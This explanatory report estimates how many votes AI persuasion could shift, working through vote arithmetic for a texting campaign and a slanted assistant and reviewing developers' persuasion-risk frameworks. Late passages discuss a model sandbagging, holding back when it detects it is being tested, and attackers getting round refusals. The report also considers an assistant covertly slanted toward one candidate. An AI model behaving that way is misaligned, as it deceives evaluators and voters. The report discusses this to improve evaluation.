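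Follower counts can mislead as well. OpenAI found a propaganda account on X with 17,000 followers, but someone had created it in 2014 under another name, used it for three days, and then left it idle for almost ten years. The operators had probably taken over an abandoned account, which would mean that few of its followers had chosen to follow their propaganda.

Operators' own reports are no more reliable, since operators have a reason to impress whoever pays them. The Iranian operation used a deceptive calculation to measure its impact on social media. The Russian operation asked ChatGPT to find events in its target countries that the operation could claim credit for, even if it had played no part in them.

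The number of operations that companies catch is also a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That total includes scams and attempts by governments to control their own populations, and it could rise without any increase in propaganda if investigators get better at finding networks.

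Public concern doesn't measure effects on votes either. NHPR reports that 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, but that concern may point to a different harm. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as invented, and that the gradual loss of trust in institutions may be a bigger threat than changed votes. The vote formula leaves out this loss of trust, and election results can't measure it.

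To estimate a campaign's effect on votes, an evaluator needs to find out how many people in the relevant electorate saw the content and how often, then combine those figures with an effect measured in a randomised experiment. Researchers depend on social media companies to share data on who saw what, a dependence Saifuddin calls "problematic".

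## Computing the votes and setting a risk threshold

Researchers can also forecast a future campaign's total effect by multiplying the number of people it would reach by the effect per person measured in a randomised experiment. The two cases below do this for a campaign that texts strangers and for an assistant that voters already use. The arithmetic is illustrative because the inputs come from different countries and years, and nobody has observed either total.

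In Case A, a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters, and 1.2% of them have a conversation with its AI, the rate Vector Political reported for 2026. In Case B, 8% of a state's 5,000,000 voters get election information from an assistant that favours one candidate. The 8% is Pew's figure for all chatbots together. In both cases, 4% of the people who converse change their vote, towards the lower end of the range estimated for Canada and Poland. A third of those changes last until election day, because about a third of the shift in candidate preferences remained after a month in the American experiment. Neither case includes an opposing campaign.

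| Step | Case A: texting campaign | Case B: slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| People who converse | 12,000 | 400,000 |
| Votes changed at first (4%) | 480 | 16,000 |
| Votes still changed on election day (one third) | 160 | 5,333 |
| Votes after a field discount of 14% | 22 | 747 |

Although its AI is no more persuasive, Case B produces 33 times as many votes because it has five times as many voters and nearly seven times the conversation rate.

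Case B probably overstates what a slanted assistant could do, because the 4% comes from chatbots that argued openly for a candidate. An assistant that has to look neutral might change only 0.4% of its users' votes, which would leave 75 votes after the discount. Case B also assumes that all 400,000 people use the same assistant, so the total would halve if half of them used a competitor's.

The discount could be wrong in the other direction. The experts Chen and colleagues consulted gave the 14% figure for video advertisements, and people who ask an assistant questions are probably more attentive than people watching an ad. With its other assumptions unchanged, Case B could yield between 750 and 5,300 votes.

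### Which terms matter most

The next table starts from the discounted totals and changes one term at a time. The low and high values are roughly the extremes found in surveys, experiments and field reports so far.

| Term | Low and high values | Case A, votes | Case B, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation rate, texting | 0.4% to 3.5% | 7 to 65 | |
| Conversation rate, assistant | 3% to 40% | | 280 to 3,733 |
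| Immediate effect on votes | 1% to 7% | 6 to 39 | 187 to 1,307 |
| Field discount | 1% to 60% | 2 to 96 | 53 to 3,200 |
| Retention | 14% to 100% | 9 to 67 | 314 to 2,240 |
| Offset | 54% to none | 10 to 22 | 343 to 747 |

The field discount matters most, because the experts' highest answer was 60 times their lowest. The conversation rate comes next. An opponent with an equally good chatbot and equal reach could cancel the whole gain, but that is much more likely in Case A than in Case B.

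With every term except the offset at its lowest value, Case B yields 2 votes. With every term at its highest, it yields 84,000. All four terms are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, so this range is too wide. If the errors are independent, and each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the ranges combine like this:

**combined range = exp √[(ln R_c)² + (ln R_e)² + (ln R_f)² + (ln R_r)²]**

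Each R is a term's high value divided by its low value. For Case B, these ratios are about 13, 7, 60 and 7, and the combined range is 265-fold, from about 26 to 6,800 votes.

Knowing the field discount exactly would shrink the range to 44-fold, while knowing the immediate effect exactly would shrink it only to about 187-fold. Most persuasion evaluations try to measure the immediate effect, so even a perfect evaluation of this kind would leave most of the uncertainty about votes.

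### Comparing the totals with close elections

Some elections have turned on fewer votes than these estimates:

| Election | Winning margin, votes | Votes cast, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa's second congressional district, 2020 | 6 | 394,000 |
| Florida, presidential, 2000 | 537 | 6.0 million |
| Michigan, presidential, 2016 | 10,704 | 4.8 million |
| Georgia, presidential, 2020 | 11,779 | 5.0 million |

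Case B's 747 votes would have reversed the result in Florida, and with it the presidency, even if none had come from the rival. The undiscounted 5,333 votes could move a margin by nearly 10,700 if they all came from the rival, which is almost exactly Michigan's margin and a little short of Georgia's. Case A could have decided only the Iowa race, where it gives about 9 votes when scaled down to turnout there.

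These famous margins make the danger look larger than it is, because nobody knows in advance which races will be that close. For a race that polls show as level, a rough formula is:

**chance of changing the winner ≈ shift in the margin ÷ (2.5 × s)**

Here s is the standard deviation of the polls' error in the margin. If s is 3 percentage points and all 747 votes come from the rival, Case B moves the margin by 0.03 points and has about a 0.4% chance of changing the winner. Without the field discount, Case B's chance is 2.8%. With the discount, Case A's chance is about 1 in 1,700. If one candidate leads by 6 points, each of these chances falls to about a seventh.

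An assistant used nationwide would shift votes in every close race at once. Across ten evenly matched races like the one in Case B, the chance that it changes the winner of at least one is about 4%, if the polling errors are independent.

### How large a field trial would have to be

A field trial that measured votes could replace several of these guesses with a single estimate. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately:

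**n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²**

In this formula, p is the candidate's vote share and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a near-even vote (p = 0.5) and an effect of half a percentage point (d = 0.005), n is about 157,000.

Half a point is close to what Case B implies for assistant users soon after the conversation, since 14% of 4 points is 0.56. By election day only 0.19 points remain, and detecting that would take about 1.1 million people per group.

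A trial with 5,000 people per group might easily find no difference, and its 95% confidence interval would then run from about −2 to +2 percentage points. A lasting 2-point effect among Case B's 400,000 users would amount to almost 8,000 votes, which is more than Case B's undiscounted total, so a null result from this trial couldn't rule out Case B.

The 157,000 figure is also correct only if researchers know how each person voted. With a secret ballot, they would have to randomise whole precincts (the small areas that report results separately). Neighbours tend to vote alike, which multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of voters in a precinct and ρ is the share of the variation in votes that lies between precincts. With 1,000 voters per precinct and a ρ of 0.05, the trial would need about 8 million people per group. If adjusting for earlier election results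 cut ρ to 0.002, the trial would need about 470,000 per group.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Developers can't run trials of this size before each release, so their safety rules mostly depend on what a model can do in a test. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion.

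OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed its persuasion category. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of the challenges need societal solutions.

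OpenAI's argument is strongest on severity. A changed election result kills nobody directly and has no agreed dollar value, so a threshold defined in deaths and dollars can't be applied to votes. The argument is weaker on whether the harm can be remedied, because courts rarely order a new election, and never do so over a slant that nobody has discovered. An outcome is "net new" if nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Case A probably fails this test, since volunteers could have held 12,000 text conversations in 2021. Case B is more likely to pass, although search engines and newspapers already gave their owners some of the same power.

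According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion instead through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. If these measures work, fewer campaigns like Case A should use OpenAI's models. They offer less protection in Case B if the company enforcing the rules is also slanting the assistant.

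In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even among the capabilities it only researches. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was milder, telling Fortune (2025) that he thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as its models approached the cybersecurity thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to public release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new position on persuasion, so the 2025 text is still the best guide.

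### Google DeepMind's level and how it tests for it

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes what the company calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional severe harm. The definition includes a baseline for "additional", which is a world without generative AI, but doesn't specify how many beliefs or votes would have to change for the effect to count as substantial.

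Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the level before its next assessment. Experts look more closely at any model that crosses this threshold. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels is acceptable to deploy as far as severe risks are concerned, so a negative test result can directly permit a release. In April 2026 the company added a tier of less severe risks for weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation.

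Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such a test, for which the company recruited 610 people through Prolific. Some talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them and could use a supplied list of manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

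Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but not by enough to come near the alert threshold. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without being significantly more effective.

The flashcards are a sensible baseline, and measuring an action as well as an opinion makes the test more relevant to votes. But the study was small, with a reported 421 people in the persuasion condition and 189 in the flashcard condition. If 30% of the flashcard group signed a petition, groups of this size could reliably reveal only a difference of at least about 11 percentage points, which is far larger than any effect on votes considered here. Finding no significant improvement over the previous model is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

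Google DeepMind reports the results as odds ratios, which can't be converted into votes without the underlying percentages. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 30% to 46%, or from 2% to 4%. The company also doesn't publish the value of the alert threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it the model was. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticizes the framework more broadly for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

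The company has since tested much more widely, in nine studies with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, which King (2026) describes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers the same programme, which tested persuasion on public policy, finance and health. Success in one of these areas didn't predict success in another, and the models were least effective on health. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use a low score on dietary supplements to dismiss a risk to elections. King also warns that behaviour in these studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

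### The European code, Anthropic and the UK institute

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. The others are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies define their own measurable risk tiers and explain which risks they will accept. The code sets no maximum effect on opinions or votes, so two signatories could test similar models and reach different decisions. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks that risk.

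Anthropic also signed the code. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the new version doesn't appear to set a threshold for persuasion. The company deals with political manipulation mainly by banning influence operations in its usage rules and investigating misuse. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI includes harmful manipulation among the three dangerous capabilities it assesses, along with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

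The UK AI Security Institute has not set a risk threshold either, and it can't block a model's release because it isn't a regulator. Its published experiments have supplied some of the best estimates of how much AI persuades people immediately and how much of that effect lasts, but a developer or a government still has to decide how large an effect is too large.

### From a tolerable risk to a test score

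None of these organisations has published a threshold in votes, but one can be calculated from a limit on the chance of changing the winner. Suppose a government decides that no AI system should add more than a 1% chance of changing the winner of a level statewide race. The choice of 1% is a political judgement. With s at 3 percentage points, the chance reaches 1% when the margin moves by 0.075 points. In Case B's electorate, that is a change in the margin of about 3,760 votes, or 1,880 people switching sides.

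Dividing the number of switchers by the other terms gives the immediate effect that a model would need:

| Case | Effect needed with a field discount of 14% | Effect needed with no discount |
|---|---|---|
| A: texting campaign | 67% | 9.4% |
| B: slanted assistant | 10% | 1.4% |

A model that changes 4% of votes in a survey would stay below the limit in three of these four cells and exceed it in the last. An evaluator can't set a pass mark for persuasiveness without choosing a route and a field discount. A single pass mark for every use of a model would be too strict for texting campaigns or too lax for assistants.

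The calculation also needs a baseline. At 3 cents each, Case A's million texts would cost $30,000, which would also buy 600,000 views of a YouTube advertisement at election-season prices. With the average effect found for presidential advertisements in 2016 (0.7 percentage points, though with wide uncertainty) and the same deductions, those views would gain 196 votes, compared with 22 in Case A. A campaign that moved money from video to AI texting would therefore probably gain fewer votes at present.

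### What a low score can rule out

A low score rules out little if someone can easily raise it. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. If the two gains multiplied, which nobody has shown, a model that changed 2% of votes when first tested could later change 3.8%. In its framework, OpenAI likewise treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

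This makes it important to test modified versions. Fortune reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned models are among the versions most likely to score higher than the original on persuasion.

A model can also score low because it refuses. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This measures willingness, which is useful for judging a company's safeguards, but not how persuasive the refusing models would be if an attacker got round their refusals. OpenAI's rules for the risks it still tracks call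 for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and a persuasion test should do the same.

A model might also hold back because it detects that it is being tested, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. An evaluator can look for this by comparing the model's arguments in the experiment with those it writes in ordinary use, or by checking whether a little more training produces a suspiciously large improvement.

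Evaluators can draw a stronger conclusion if they have seriously tried to make the model persuasive. Suppose they tried several prompts, trained the model on successful conversations and removed its refusals, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect was still only 1%. They could then reasonably rule out a large effect from that model, with those methods, on people like the participants. They would need to repeat the work when better methods appeared.

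Limited reach can be a better reason to dismiss a threat. Even if Case A's chatbot converted everyone it talked to, the campaign would gain only 560 votes after accounting for forgetting and the field discount. An evaluator can therefore largely set aside the texting campaign without knowing how persuasive the next model will be, as long as the conversation rate stays near 1%. The same reasoning doesn't work for Case B's assistant, which would gain nearly 19,000 votes if it converted everyone it talked to.

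### What a high score can establish

A high score shows that a model can change the minds of people who have agreed to talk to it, but not that anyone can get voters to talk to it. A model that changed 20% of votes in a survey would gain about 110 votes in Case A and 3,700 in Case B.

Evaluators also can't tell how much risk a high score adds until they compare it with what people could already do. If a model that anyone can download scores equally well, releasing another adds little for a campaign like Case A. In its framework, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how widely it will deploy its own. The existence of an equally capable public model is less reassuring in Case B, where the danger comes from control of a popular assistant.

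A high score should therefore lead the evaluator to ask how many people discuss politics with the product, who can change its instructions, and whether anyone outside the company would notice a slant. If the audience is large and the controls are weak, there is a good case for acting before anyone has measured an effect on votes, since a trial large enough to detect one might take longer than the election campaign.

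### What an evaluation report should state

A reader should be able to redo the vote calculation with different assumptions. For that, the report needs to give:

- the threat: who would use the model, on which electorate, and how they would reach it
- the outcome measured (policy opinion, candidate preference, stated vote or recorded action), and whether its units are scale points or percentage points
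- what the control group did, and how the AI compared with the advertisement, canvasser or search engine it would replace
- the exact version of the model, every prompt and training method tried, how often it refused, and the best result as well as the average
- how the researchers recruited and paid participants, and how many dropped out of each group
- the persuasive effect with its confidence interval, and the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected
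- retention in the same people, with the number of days since the conversation
- the conversation rate, including what counts as a conversation and whether the denominator is people or messages
- the field discount and where it came from, with the total also given without it
- any allowance for opposing campaigns
- the resulting range of votes, which term contributes most to its width, and the margin of a real election of similar size
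- the risk threshold, fixed before the test, with the name of whoever set it and what they will do if the model crosses it
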